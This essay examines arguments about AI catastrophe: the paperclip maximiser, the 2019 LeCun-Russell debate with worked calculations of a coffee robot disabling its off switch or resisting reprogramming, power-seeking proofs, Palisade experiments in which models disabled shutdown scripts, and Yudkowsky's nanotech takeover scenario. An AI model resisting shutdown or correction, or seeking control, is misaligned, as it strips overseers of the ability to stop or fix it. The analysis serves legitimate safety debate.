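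Bostrom returns to paperclips later in the paper, when he discusses what could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers might make a mistake in designing the machine's goals, and the resulting superintelligence might convert first the Earth and then parts of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". In the same paragraph, he describes two failures that don't involve paperclips: the builders might make a machine that serves only themselves, or the machine might create a world that looks desirable now but lacks things essential to human flourishing. He had therefore given alternatives to the paperclip example before anyone attacked it. He still recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could help against other dangers.

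Later writers embellished the story. In Hanania's *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, it involves a paperclip company whose "stupid executives" expect a more efficient factory. Bostrom's paper has no company or executives, so a critic who mocks their stupidity is attacking a later addition.

One argument in the paper does depend on the single overriding goal. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would keep whatever top goal it started with, because an agent that wants X has a reason not to start wanting Y if it expects that change to make X less likely. He offered this as good news, since a friendly machine would stay friendly. But he restricted the argument to machines with one clearly identified top goal, which humans may not have, and he recommended building superintelligence with such a goal. So critics who say that nobody would build a machine with one overriding goal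 are rejecting something Bostrom proposed, although the goal he proposed was friendliness.

### Pinker's "artificially stupid" machine

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has argued against the paperclip maximiser for years. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an excerpt from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, contains a full version of his case. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they assume that humans would be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also assume that the AI would be clever enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet too dim to understand what people had asked for. Pinker writes that engineers could not forget to install the ability to balance conflicting goals, because that ability "is intelligence". In Quillette's *Steven Pinker* (2018), an email interview,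 he called a machine that pursued one goal and ignored all others "artificially stupid", and said that no technologically sophisticated society would invent and empower it.

The parts of this objection vary in strength. The paperclips themselves hardly matter, and Pinker knows this, since in the same passage he mocks an AI that floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level. In a conversation with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (*Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*, Future of Life Institute, 2020), he added that human bodies are a poor source of iron for paperclips, which is true but matters only if the machine's goal requires iron.

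Pinker's point about single goals is more serious. He told Russell that a car's designers do not aim only at getting from A to B as fast as possible. They also fit brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. Pinker wrote that even his food processor has a safety guard, in a letter that the biologist Jerry Coyne published on the website Why Evolution Is True as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019).

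To apply the replacement test, suppose the machine has several goals instead of one. It manages a factory on a fixed budget, and its score counts output and worker safety but not the cleanliness of the river next door. Any money spent on keeping the river clean could have raised the score instead, so the machine spends nothing on the river. Its makers could protect the river by adding it to the score, but anything else they forgot would still be exposed. An incomplete list of goals is therefore enough to cause the harm, even if the list has more than one goal.

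A longer list should still reduce the damage, which weakens the argument for extinction in particular. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, denies that getting most of the list right would help much, because dialing nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly does not reach somebody who is 90 percent similar to the person you wanted. This comparison assumes that human values are like phone numbers, which is the point in dispute. Many goals do tolerate small errors, and a dinner with slightly too much salt is still edible.

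The claim that balancing goals "is intelligence" targets the orthogonality thesis itself. If competence brought sensible goals with it, Bostrom's argument would fail whatever goal replaced the paperclips. But Pinker also accepts the thesis. He told Russell that it was a "fancy-schmancy" way of stating the philosopher David Hume's distinction between what we want and how well we get it, and he writes in his book that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". On that view, intelligence helps an agent balance the goals it already has but doesn't supply a missing one. *Paperclip maximizer*, an encyclopedia-style article on the example, answers the charge of "super-stupidity" by arguing that turning the world into paperclips would be stupid for a human, who also values life, love and variety. The machine, it argues, values none of these, and revising its goal would lead to fewer paperclips.

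Pinker has a better argument about language. He points out that a robot told to "grab the waiter" would pick the man up only in a television comedy. A machine that could outwit humanity would certainly understand such a request. It could understand what people mean without having the goal of doing it, but engineers might give it that goal, and its skill at interpretation would then help us. Whether they can do this reliably is a question about the core mechanism, and both the literal-minded genie and the comedy robot distract from it.

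The rest of the objection is about whether people would build such a machine. In the letter to Coyne, Pinker accused Russell of a "two-step" common among those who spread fear of AI, in which they imagine a technology without obvious safeguards and then announce that it needs safeguards. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker supports his confidence in engineers with the safety record of modern societies, where death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the early twentieth century. This argument doesn't depend on the paperclips being silly. The harms can happen only if somebody builds a misaligned machine and lets it act, and Pinker is giving evidence that engineers would not. The weakness in his evidence is that, by his own account, governments and engineers improved safety by using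 "feedback from accident statistics", which means that the accidents came first. Bostrom and Russell worry about a machine that could prevent people from correcting it after the first serious accident.

### Machines without malice

Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of the magazine *Skeptic*, objected to a different feature of AI disaster stories, the "evil" superintelligence. In an article that Torres quotes at length, Shermer wrote that expecting one means assuming it would have traits such as vengeance and bellicosity, which no programmer would bother to include. Torres replied that serious researchers don't expect an evil machine. They worry about harm done without malice, as when builders who don't hate ants destroy ant colonies to put up a suburb.

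The paperclip example doesn't involve malice, so Shermer's point is a straw man if he meant it as an answer to Bostrom, though it is a fair answer to many films. Shermer also borrowed a stronger claim from the science writer Michael Chorost, that an AI without feelings could not want anything. If that were true and wanting were necessary for the harm, the core mechanism would fail, because such an AI would have no goals of any kind. Torres answers with the mathematician Olle Häggström's example of a heat-seeking missile, which pursues its target without any feelings. The missile can hit an aircraft whether or not we call this pursuit "wanting".

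Shermer also argued that most technologies improve gradually, so there would be "time enough" to see a superintelligence coming. Torres treated this as a misunderstanding, replying that AI differs from cars because AI can help design better AI. But Torres also admitted that nobody knows how probable runaway improvement is. Their disagreement is therefore about the probability of a fast takeoff, which the threat model may need, and Shermer's doubt is legitimate.

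### Hanania and the limits of intelligence

Hanania, a political commentator who describes his confidence on the subject as "pretty low", accepts the paperclip goal for the sake of argument and asks how the machine would win. It would start as a program in Silicon Valley and have to defeat, among others, the Chinese Communist Party. He suspects that extra intelligence soon stops helping with most problems, because they are either too easy or too hard. More intelligence doesn't help someone who already understands why 5 × 5 = 25, and he thinks no amount of it would persuade Xi Jinping to resign and dream of playing cornerback for the Kansas City Chiefs.

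Hanania thinks taking over the world is one of the hard problems. Programs became unbeatable at chess by playing against themselves, which works because the simulated game is identical to the real one. A program can't practise taking over the world this way, because nobody has an accurate model of the world, and testing one would require the control the machine is trying to get. Complexity also grows faster than the number of people, since a party of three contains three pairs of people and a party of six contains fifteen. Hanania concludes that a truly intelligent paperclip maximiser might realise this and settle for making its company more efficient, which is what its owners wanted.

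This objection applies whatever the machine's goal is. A machine with the goal of curing cancer or raising advertising revenue faces the same obstacles. If Hanania is right, the last step of the usual argument fails, because a misaligned superintelligence would not be powerful enough to defeat people's attempts to stop it.

Hanania had illustrated the takeover with a comic plan in which the machine manipulates the governor of California and works its way up through American politics. Several readers replied that killing people is easier than governing them and doesn't require a detailed model of society. Another pointed out that a driver can cross the United States without predicting what every other driver will do. In his follow-up, Hanania conceded that his argument from complexity "seems wrong now". The political plan was one route to takeover, and the difficulty he had found in it didn't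 apply to the others.

Hanania kept a narrower version of the objection, taken from a debate between Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson had suggested imagining Einstein sped up a thousandfold. Pinker replied that science depends on experiments as well as thought, and that particle accelerators and clinical trials run at the pace of the physical world. If thinking takes half the time of a research project and experiments take the other half, thinking a thousand times faster makes the whole project only about twice as fast. This limit would apply to any route to catastrophe that needs new experimental science, though less to one that relies on software or persuasion. Hanania concluded that it doesn't rule out a superintelligence able to destroy humanity but might give people more time.

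Pinker goes further and doubts that "superintelligence" means anything. In 2018 he knew of no project to build artificial general intelligence, an AI able to handle the full range of intellectual tasks. In Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), an interviewer told him that OpenAI had made it the company's goal. He answered that the idea was as incoherent as a "general machine", since no single scale of intelligence covers all possible minds. He may be right about the scale, but a threat model only requires a system good enough at the particular things that would let it escape control. A set of separate abilities could include all of them.

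### The debate of September 2019

In the autumn of 2019, several prominent researchers argued in public about instrumental convergence. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where it started a long argument in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (Pace, 2019) records that argument.

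LeCun and Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, humans have that drive because they evolved in competition with one another, and intelligence no more creates it "than horns do". The inference that AI has no survival instinct because it never needed to evolve appears in the article's subheading. This argument has the same form as the one about the burst pipe, since evolution may be only one of several causes of a survival instinct.

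A commenter named Elliot Olds suggested another cause. An AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being switched off, because it can't trade when it is off. Russell then put the point in mathematical form, using a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, but the robot has a button that disables the human. The best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button, even though the robot feels no hatred and has no instinct to survive. Russell said nobody could answer this, because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

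The paperclip maximiser and the coffee-fetching robot illustrate different claims, although The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) described them as essentially the same. Bostrom chose the absurd goal of making paperclips to show that a superintelligence could have any goal. Russell used coffee to show that even an ordinary, harmless goal gives a machine a reason to keep itself running.

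### Working through the coffee problem

Russell's example is a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing choices in which each action leads to certain outcomes with certain probabilities and rewards. We can put numbers in it. Delivering the coffee earns the robot 1. If the robot leaves the human alone, the human switches it off before the delivery with probability 0.05, and it earns nothing. Disabling the human prevents this but costs the robot k, for the time and effort involved. The two plans are worth

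- leave the human alone: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95;
- disable the human: 1 − k.

The robot disables the human when 1 − k is greater than 0.95, that is, when k is below 0.05. In Russell's version, disabling the button doesn't reduce the robot's reward, so k is zero and any chance of being switched off is enough. When k is above zero, the chance has to be large enough to outweigh it. In general, if the chance of being switched off is p and the delivery is worth R, the robot disables the human when k < pR.

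Pinker's examples against self-preservation fit this calculation. He told Russell that an iPhone does nothing to stop its owner dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony. The iPhone isn't choosing between plans. The bee's sting serves the colony better than its survival would, so dying is the better plan. Under the calculation, a planner stays on when doing so helps enough with its goal, so these cases refute only the stronger claim that every intelligent system must preserve itself at any cost.

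Now suppose the designers subtract a penalty of 0.1 from the robot's score for disabling a human. That plan is then worth at most 0.9, which is less than 0.95, so the robot leaves the human alone. The penalty works in this problem without anyone having to remove a survival instinct.

The penalty works less well if the problem changes a little. Suppose the robot can also lock the kitchen door, which keeps the human away from the switch at a cost of 0.01. The penalty doesn't cover this, so locking the door is worth 0.99 and the robot locks it. Or suppose the robot has 100 deliveries to make, and before each one the human switches it off for good with probability 0.05. If the robot leaves the human alone, it can expect to make about 18.9 deliveries. If it disables the human at the start, it makes all 100. The penalty would now have to exceed 81 to prevent this, so a designer who chose 0.1 after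 testing the robot on one cup of coffee would have set it far too low.

A designer can also remove the incentive instead of outweighing it. If the robot gets a reward of 1 whether it delivers the coffee or is switched off, leaving the human alone is worth 1 and disabling the human is worth 1 − k, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But the two rewards must match, because if the reward for being switched off is larger, the robot will try to get itself switched off.

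Russell proposes making the robot uncertain about what people want. Suppose it believes that the human reaches for the switch only when delivering the coffee would do harm, valued at −2. Disabling the human is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 2 − k, or 0.85 − k, while letting the human use the switch is still worth 0.95. The robot accepts being switched off because it expects the human to have a good reason. This works only as long as the robot believes that the human knows better.

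### LeCun's five replies

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell. In the first of his five replies, LeCun said that the robot loses its incentive to preserve itself once it has brought the coffee, so one can switch it off then. That is correct for a single cup, but the single cup is a detail of the example. If the robot has a standing job instead, as in the calculation with 100 deliveries, the incentive lasts as long as the job does.

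His next two replies concerned safeguards. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safety terms, and "rather incompetent" not to have a way of adding new terms when problems appeared. He later compared a machine without such terms to a car without brakes. These replies address the mechanism, because a threat model that assumes a dangerous objective has to explain why anyone would give a machine that objective. The penalty calculation shows that the safety terms can work, but that designers have to anticipate the door and the 100 deliveries.

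Adding terms to the objective later is harder to rely on, because the robot has a reason to resist corrections too. Suppose that, instead of switching the robot off, the human might reprogram it to fetch tea. The robot's current objective gives no value to a cup of tea, so the calculation is the same as before, and the robot has the same reason to prevent the change. LeCun plans to correct the objective after it goes wrong, but Russell's argument implies that a capable machine with a fixed objective would try to stop him. LeCun can answer that engineers will make the machine accept corrections, but that is an additional safeguard, and it has to work before the others are needed.

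In the last two replies, LeCun questioned how powerful such a machine would be. He wrote that physics limits any machine, and that even a virus can kill something far more intelligent than itself. He also argued that a second machine designed only to stop the first would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Like Hanania's objection, these replies target the step where the machine defeats human resistance, and they apply as much to a stock-trading AI as to a coffee robot. The reply about specialised machines is the weaker of the two, because LeCun gave no evidence that it holds for conflicts in the open world, and Bengio, summarising Russell's side, pointed out that an armed defender might have the wrong objective too.

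### Brakes, Facebook and what remained in dispute

Zador questioned whether disabling the human was the best plan, since other people might retaliate or build "protector robots". His objection amounts to saying that k is large. If an attack on the human gives others a 10 percent chance of destroying the robot before it delivers the coffee, the attack is worth at most 0.9, and the robot does better to leave the human alone. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to prevent. Zador's alternative removed the violence from the example, but people would still lose control of the robot.

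Zador then offered an analogy. Someone asked for two numbers that add up to 4 could answer 642 and −638, he wrote, but that solution is not a natural or likely one. This is a better objection, because it concerns what machines in general tend to do rather than what one invented robot would do. Russell had shown that disabling a human can be the best solution to a problem, but not how common such problems are.

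The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values. Russell answered that people were already doing it all the time. In what he called the standard model of AI, designers write down a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. His examples included social media systems that choose content to maximise clicks. He compared the things such objectives leave out to externalities in economics, such as pollution that doesn't appear in a company's accounts.

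Pinker likes to cite Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because that is what building bridges means. Pinker takes the remark as reassurance that safe AI is just AI. But in the debate Russell said "We need to change the way we do AI", which implies that the field did not yet treat safety as part of building AI.

LeCun cited Facebook in support of his view. He said it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He argued that companies notice bad effects and change the objective, just as societies change their laws. Russell thought the story proved his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example supports each of them on a different step. It shows that competent engineers do install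 bad objectives in powerful systems, contrary to the suggestion that only stupid people would, and that people corrected one without resistance from the machine. But Facebook's system had no way of planning to keep its old objective, so its passivity is weak evidence of how a system capable of such planning would behave.

LeCun wrote in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world. Until someone did, he said, people in the debate were "arguing about the sex of angels". This was a reasonable objection to urgency at the time, but it is weaker now that companies give AI systems tools and long tasks to carry out on their own.

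Bengio and LeCun also disagreed about using one AI to supervise another. LeCun suggested that a second, equally powerful AI could set the first one's objective, like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network generates images and another judges them. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge stays fixed while the generator keeps optimising against it, the generator converges on a single kind of output that the judge happens to score highly. He thought much research remained, but didn't consider the problem unsolvable.

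By the end, the two sides had narrowed their differences, and their remaining disagreements had nothing to do with the coffee-fetching robot. LeCun proposed that everyone could agree that designers can't predict all the consequences of an objective and must therefore be able to update it. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem and that Russell would not. Zador allowed that "killer robots" might stand for all the frightening things the technology could lead to, although he considered them a distraction from more serious issues.

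### What the argument assumes about environments and rewards

Alex Turner, a researcher who was trying to prove results about instrumental convergence at the time, later criticised both sides on his website, TurnTrout. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, and thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points, but he found the debate "really, really confused". He thought the participants should have specified an environment that represents the real world and stated their beliefs about which objectives an AI might have. They could then have discussed how likely it was that seeking power would be the best plan, or that a system would learn to seek power.

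These assumptions affect what proportion of possible objectives favour staying on. Suppose an AI can end up in one of four situations, three that require it to be running and one in which it is switched off. If we choose its objective by giving each situation a random score, each is equally likely to score highest, so three quarters of the possible objectives favour staying on. If 99 situations require it to be running and there is still only one in which it is off, the proportion rises to 99 percent. But if there is only one situation that requires it to be running and three different ways of being off, the proportion falls to a quarter.

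Turner and four colleagues proved a much more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In many environments where somebody can shut an agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. This answers Zador's analogy about 642 and −638, since in those environments the power-seeking solution is the usual one. Pinker and LeCun can still reply that engineers don't choose objectives at random. Engineers can deliberately pick one of the minority that make shutdown acceptable, if they can recognise it.

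Both sides of the debate also treated the reward as the machine's goal, an assumption Turner has since come to doubt. In a note added to his criticism, he calls it a misconception that can seriously damage one's understanding of AI. He writes that "reward chisels circuits into the AI", meaning that training strengthens whatever processes inside the system led to the rewarded behaviour. A robot rewarded for delivering coffee may end up with a habit of walking to the kitchen, or a liking for praise, instead of a desire to maximise deliveries. A proof about the best plan for earning reward therefore doesn't show what a trained system will do. This weakens Russell's argument. It also weakens LeCun's reply, because if rewards don't install goals directly, adding a safety term to the reward doesn't guarantee that safety will become one of the machine's goals.

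Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether trained systems resist shutdown. In 2025, Palisade Research, an American non-profit group, had language models work through simple maths problems on a computer and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes disabled the shutdown script and carried on, in some runs even after being told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind looked into the cause the same year and found that the models they tested stopped resisting when told clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. They concluded that the models had been confused about which instruction took priority and were not trying to survive. In Palisade's further tests, some models still resisted despite explicit instructions, at rates that depended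 heavily on the wording.

The DeepMind result counts against anyone who took the experiment as proof of a survival instinct. Russell's argument doesn't depend on such an instinct, since his robot also interferes with the switch only to finish its task. But his robot would ignore a request to allow the shutdown, because the request doesn't change its reward. Models that stop resisting when told clearly that shutdown takes priority behave more like the machines LeCun expected engineers to build. The models that kept resisting after a clear instruction are better evidence for Russell's argument, although they had little to gain from staying on to finish a maths exercise.

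## The nanotechnology scenario known as "diamondoid bacteria"

Someone who accepts that a superintelligence might have the wrong goals can still doubt, as Hanania did, that it could defeat everybody who tried to stop it. For many years, Yudkowsky answered this doubt with a story about microscopic robots. In the best-known version, from *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, an AI with internet access gets an unsuspecting person to make the first components. These components build more advanced machines, which Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria". The machines copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread through the atmosphere, and kill everyone at the same moment.

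Before the story, Yudkowsky makes the more general claim that a sufficiently intelligent system with some channel for influencing the world "will not find it difficult" to gain overwhelming power that doesn't depend on human infrastructure. He usually gives nanotechnology as the "concrete example" because other people have analysed in some detail what such machines could do. He treats it as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and as already enough to kill everyone. In the next item on the list, he names dangers that don't involve nanotechnology, such as a system that builds something smarter than itself on hacked computers. He gave these alternatives before the best-known criticism of the story appeared in 2023.

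The idea comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose book *Nanosystems* (1992) explores molecular-scale machinery, with tiny gears and arms that push reactive molecules into place. Scientists have long disputed whether it could work. In a public exchange, *Drexler Smalley Debate*, Drexler accused the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley of attacking a "straw man", saying he had proposed positioning reactive molecules, not individual atoms. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Drexler has called the idea of building things "atom by atom" a "technically inaccurate popularization". In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the charity evaluator GiveWell was "highly uncertain" whether anyone could make tiny self-replicating machines that consume the Earth's resources.

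Yudkowsky was an early optimist about nanotechnology and guessed in 1999 that it would arrive by 2010. When he later used it to illustrate the danger from AI, some critics asked how even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, which the scenario required. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 then learned to predict most of these shapes accurately, and Yudkowsky remarks in *AGI Ruin* that the objection is now less common. Those critics had attacked a detail and were wrong about it. But AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so its success doesn't show that an AI can do without experiments.

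### titotal's investigation

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal reported that the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" had no matches in Google Scholar. The earliest use titotal could find was a tweet by Yudkowsky from September 2021. The nearest real research topic was diamondoid mechanosynthesis, the building of strong, diamond-like structures by using mechanical force to position reactive molecules.

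The Nanofactory Collaboration took this up in the early 2000s. Its leading members, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, planned to start with a simple demonstration, move on to complex structures, run many assembly processes in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to complete the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

Almost everyone in the group worked on theory. titotal went through one of their papers, which simulated a microscopic tip placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tip can hold the atoms only by bonding to them. titotal compared this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and then ripping your hand away, which often pulls the brick off too. In the simulations, the better of two tips failed four times out of five. The group later reported that a more advanced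 simulation worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe. Two tips that touched could also fuse, which would be a serious problem in a factory that used huge numbers of them.

Only one experimental team joined the project. Its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, had first encountered the group as a critic. His team spent ten months on diamond and got a few poor images of its surface. Without good images, they could not have told whether they had placed any atoms, so they moved to silicon, which is much easier to work with. There they operated a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without depositing even a few carbon atoms on diamond.

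titotal guessed that at the current rate of research, factories like Drexler's were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with this kind of tip. titotal was more hopeful about nanotechnology based on DNA, which researchers have folded into boxes and flasks and have used against tumours in mice.

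The 60-year figure is based on the current rate of research, whereas Yudkowsky's story is about a superintelligence. titotal discussed AI separately, mostly considering the next decade or so and assuming no runaway improvement. Faster calculations would help, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed. An AI that hired people to do this would progress at their pace, and one that wanted to avoid relying on them would first need people to build it an automated laboratory. titotal concluded that such machines would be a poor plan for an enemy of humanity and that we would have a good chance of detecting the attempt. The collaboration's history is good evidence that humans find this work extremely hard, but weaker evidence about a superintelligence, and titotal called the discussion of AI the most speculative part of the post.

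### "Covalently bonded" bacteria

One commenter objected that human progress was the wrong measure, and that titotal should have asked whether a million superintelligences could build such machines within a few years. The commenter guessed that there was a 50 percent chance of some very powerful self-copying factory, but only about a 5 percent chance that it would be made of diamond-like material. The commenter thought there was about an 80 percent chance that a diamond-like version was possible at all, while titotal put the chance between 0 and 10 percent. Both were at least 95 percent confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria was possible if it could be made of any material. They also disagreed about time, since titotal did not believe that even a million superintelligences could run enough experiments within a year using only the Earth's resources.

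Yudkowsky said in the discussion that he had "mostly shifted" to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria because the word "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of a known way to build diamond by mechanosynthesis. titotal replied that the new wording was worse because nobody could look it up and it didn't distinguish the proposed machines from existing life. Ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, which are strong links between atoms that share electrons.

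The first commenter then suggested "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing", and titotal much preferred this as an accurate account of what Yudkowsky believed. The objection to diamond does not apply to this wording, but Yudkowsky had chosen nanotechnology because of the detailed analysis behind it, and nobody has analysed an unspecified nanofactory-like thing.

titotal wrote a second post about a related claim that Yudkowsky had been making for some fifteen years. In various wordings, he had said that weak van der Waals forces, which he compared to static cling, hold proteins together instead of covalent bonds. titotal pointed out that a protein is a covalently bonded chain, and that several kinds of force, some of them weak, hold the chain in its folded shape. Weak forces are also useful. An enzyme has to grip molecules and then let them go, which is what the simulated tip so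 often failed to do.

Yudkowsky answered that a structure is only as strong as its weakest link, so steel beams joined with Scotch tape are only as strong as the tape. He admitted that he had worded one version of the claim badly and said he would stop using it. He also restated the point of the comparison, which was that if molecular machines much stronger than living cells are possible, they set a lower bound on what a hostile superintelligence could do. He argued that evolution had not produced them because it works through small changes that must each be useful, and diamond bones might need several changes at once.

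The forum author bhauth disputed this explanation in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*. Growing diamond requires highly reactive substances that form only under extreme conditions, and maintaining those conditions takes a container much larger than a cell. bhauth argued that animals lack diamond bones because the chemistry doesn't allow them, not because evolution failed to find them. bhauth added that diamond is a poor choice as the ultimate material, since large crystals break easily and carbon fibre is stronger under tension and more reliable. A reader who knew some biochemistry suggested that enzymes might be able to build diamond, but then agreed that it would be very hard, though perhaps not impossible.

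This criticism goes further than titotal's history of the experiments because it gives a physical reason, which would apply to a superintelligence as much as to a human chemist. But it is a reason against diamond in particular. Another reader wondered why Yudkowsky cared so much about strength, since machines that had eaten a forest could lay their solar panels flat on the ground instead of raising them above the trees. If that reader is right, both sides put a lot of effort into an incidental detail.

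### An example given on request

Wheatley (2024), in *People are wrong on the internet, AI edition*, uses diamondoid bacteria to illustrate a pattern he often sees in arguments about fast takeoff. Someone asks for an example of how an AI could suddenly destroy everything, someone else gives one, and critics dismiss that example. Wheatley assumes the bacteria are science fiction, but he thinks focusing on them misses the point because an AI that knew all published science and had a large enough budget could find another method. He suggests disease instead, since natural selection has already produced diseases that medicine can't treat.

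The sequence Wheatley describes is somewhat unfair. A person who asks for a concrete story is asking for details, and every detail makes the story less likely to come true as told. Rejecting the story because those details are unlikely penalises the defender for answering the question. Wheatley is also right that dismissing one example doesn't show that an AI couldn't find another.

However, asking for an example is a sensible way to test a general claim, and if the example fails, the person who asked still needs a good one. Wheatley calls the bacteria an "off-the-cuff attempt" to make the idea concrete, but Yudkowsky had been using versions of the nanotechnology story for about ten years and considered it unusually well supported. Readers have more reason to doubt the other routes when a carefully chosen one fails than when a casual illustration does.

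Wheatley doesn't worry about fast takeoff himself. He expects weaker AI systems to cause enough trouble first to force the field to adopt adequate safety rules. He complains that critics seldom make this argument, although it is better than the one about bacteria. It applies whatever weapon the AI would use, so a defender can't answer it by proposing another weapon.

### What is left when a lower bound fails

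Yudkowsky's lower-bound argument can be written as two inequalities. Let C be what a superintelligence could do, N what Drexler's machines could do, and H what it takes to defeat humanity. If C ≥ N and N ≥ H, then C ≥ H. The first inequality fails if nobody, however intelligent, could build the machines in time to use them against us. A superintelligence might still defeat humanity in some other way, but this argument would no longer give any reason to think so.

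Defenders reply that many other designs could take the place of Drexler's. A commenter on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* read the phrase as standing for a wider class of engineered organisms that evolution could never reach. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, whose author admits to knowing little physics, argues that the space of possible designs is so large that something with similar practical effects probably exists. Freitas and Merkle had made a calculation of this kind in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). Suppose a machine needs five essential subsystems, and engineers have ten options for each, every one with an even chance of working. The chance that at least one option works for each subsystem is

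(1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁵ = 99.5 percent.

The calculation assumes that the options fail independently. If they all depend on the same premise, the answer is lower, as it was in the model of five routes. In the diamond project, for example, theorists investigated several designs for the tip, but all of them required the experimenter to get a clear image of the surface.

Slow experiments may be an obstacle for the wider threat model too, as Pinker suggested in his reply to Aaronson. Designing a new disease requires laboratory work, and robot factories require construction, though hacking and persuasion depend less on either.

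Nobody knows how far a superintelligence could make up for slow experiments. The commenter who proposed the million superintelligences suggested spreading the uncertainty over many orders of magnitude. As an illustration, the commenter gave each tenfold increase in research, beyond what humans have already done, a 5 percent chance of being enough if all smaller amounts have failed. The chance of success after k increases is then 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which passes 50 percent after fourteen increases, or a hundred trillion times as much research. The right figure for each step is unknown, and at 20 percent, three increases would bring the total to 49 percent.

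Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, defend their optimism about speed in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think this sort of engineering is mostly a matter of thinking and don't expect the experiments to take very long. They also cite the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 calculation that all the world's books would fit into a speck of dust as a success for the lower-bound method. Memory chips have not yet reached that density, but they have come surprisingly close.

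Feynman had an advantage, though, because his lower bound rested on something that existed: he knew that DNA already stored information more densely than his estimate required. Yudkowsky and Soares have a comparable example in algae, which are microscopic, run on sunlight and copy themselves in less than a day. This proves that self-copying solar-powered machines are possible, but not that anyone can build ones that overwhelm ordinary life, since algae have existed for a very long time without doing so.

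Yudkowsky's general claim is that a superintelligence could become independent of human infrastructure, and in his story self-copying nanomachines give it both a weapon and a replacement for human industry. Wheatley's disease would supply only the weapon, so an AI that used it while people still ran the power stations and chip factories would soon be without electricity or spare parts. One commenter on *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* argued that AI takeover doesn't need nanotechnology, because a future society might depend on millions of robots that an AI could hack all at once. Another replied that using nanotechnology or biotechnology to avoid the need for giant supply chains was "kind of central in the whole FOOM story" (FOOM is a nickname for runaway self-improvement).

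Both commenters can be right, because they have different conclusions in mind. A superintelligence with robots instead of nanomachines could still defeat humanity eventually, but people would have to build the robots first, which would take years and happen in plain view. A third commenter, in another discussion, suggested that if a weakly superhuman AI had nothing better than robot factories, people might get two or three attempts to correct it. *AGI Ruin* argues that people will get only one. Diamond is therefore incidental to Yudkowsky's argument, but the sudden attack he describes, soon after a superintelligence appears, depends on some technology that quickly makes the AI independent of human industry.

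### Whether the 2025 book dropped the scenario

That third commenter also praised Yudkowsky for dropping his "long-standing focus on exotic nanotech" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But Clara Collier reports in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, that the book's fictional takeover does include "tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond", which she calls a "Yudkowsky classic".

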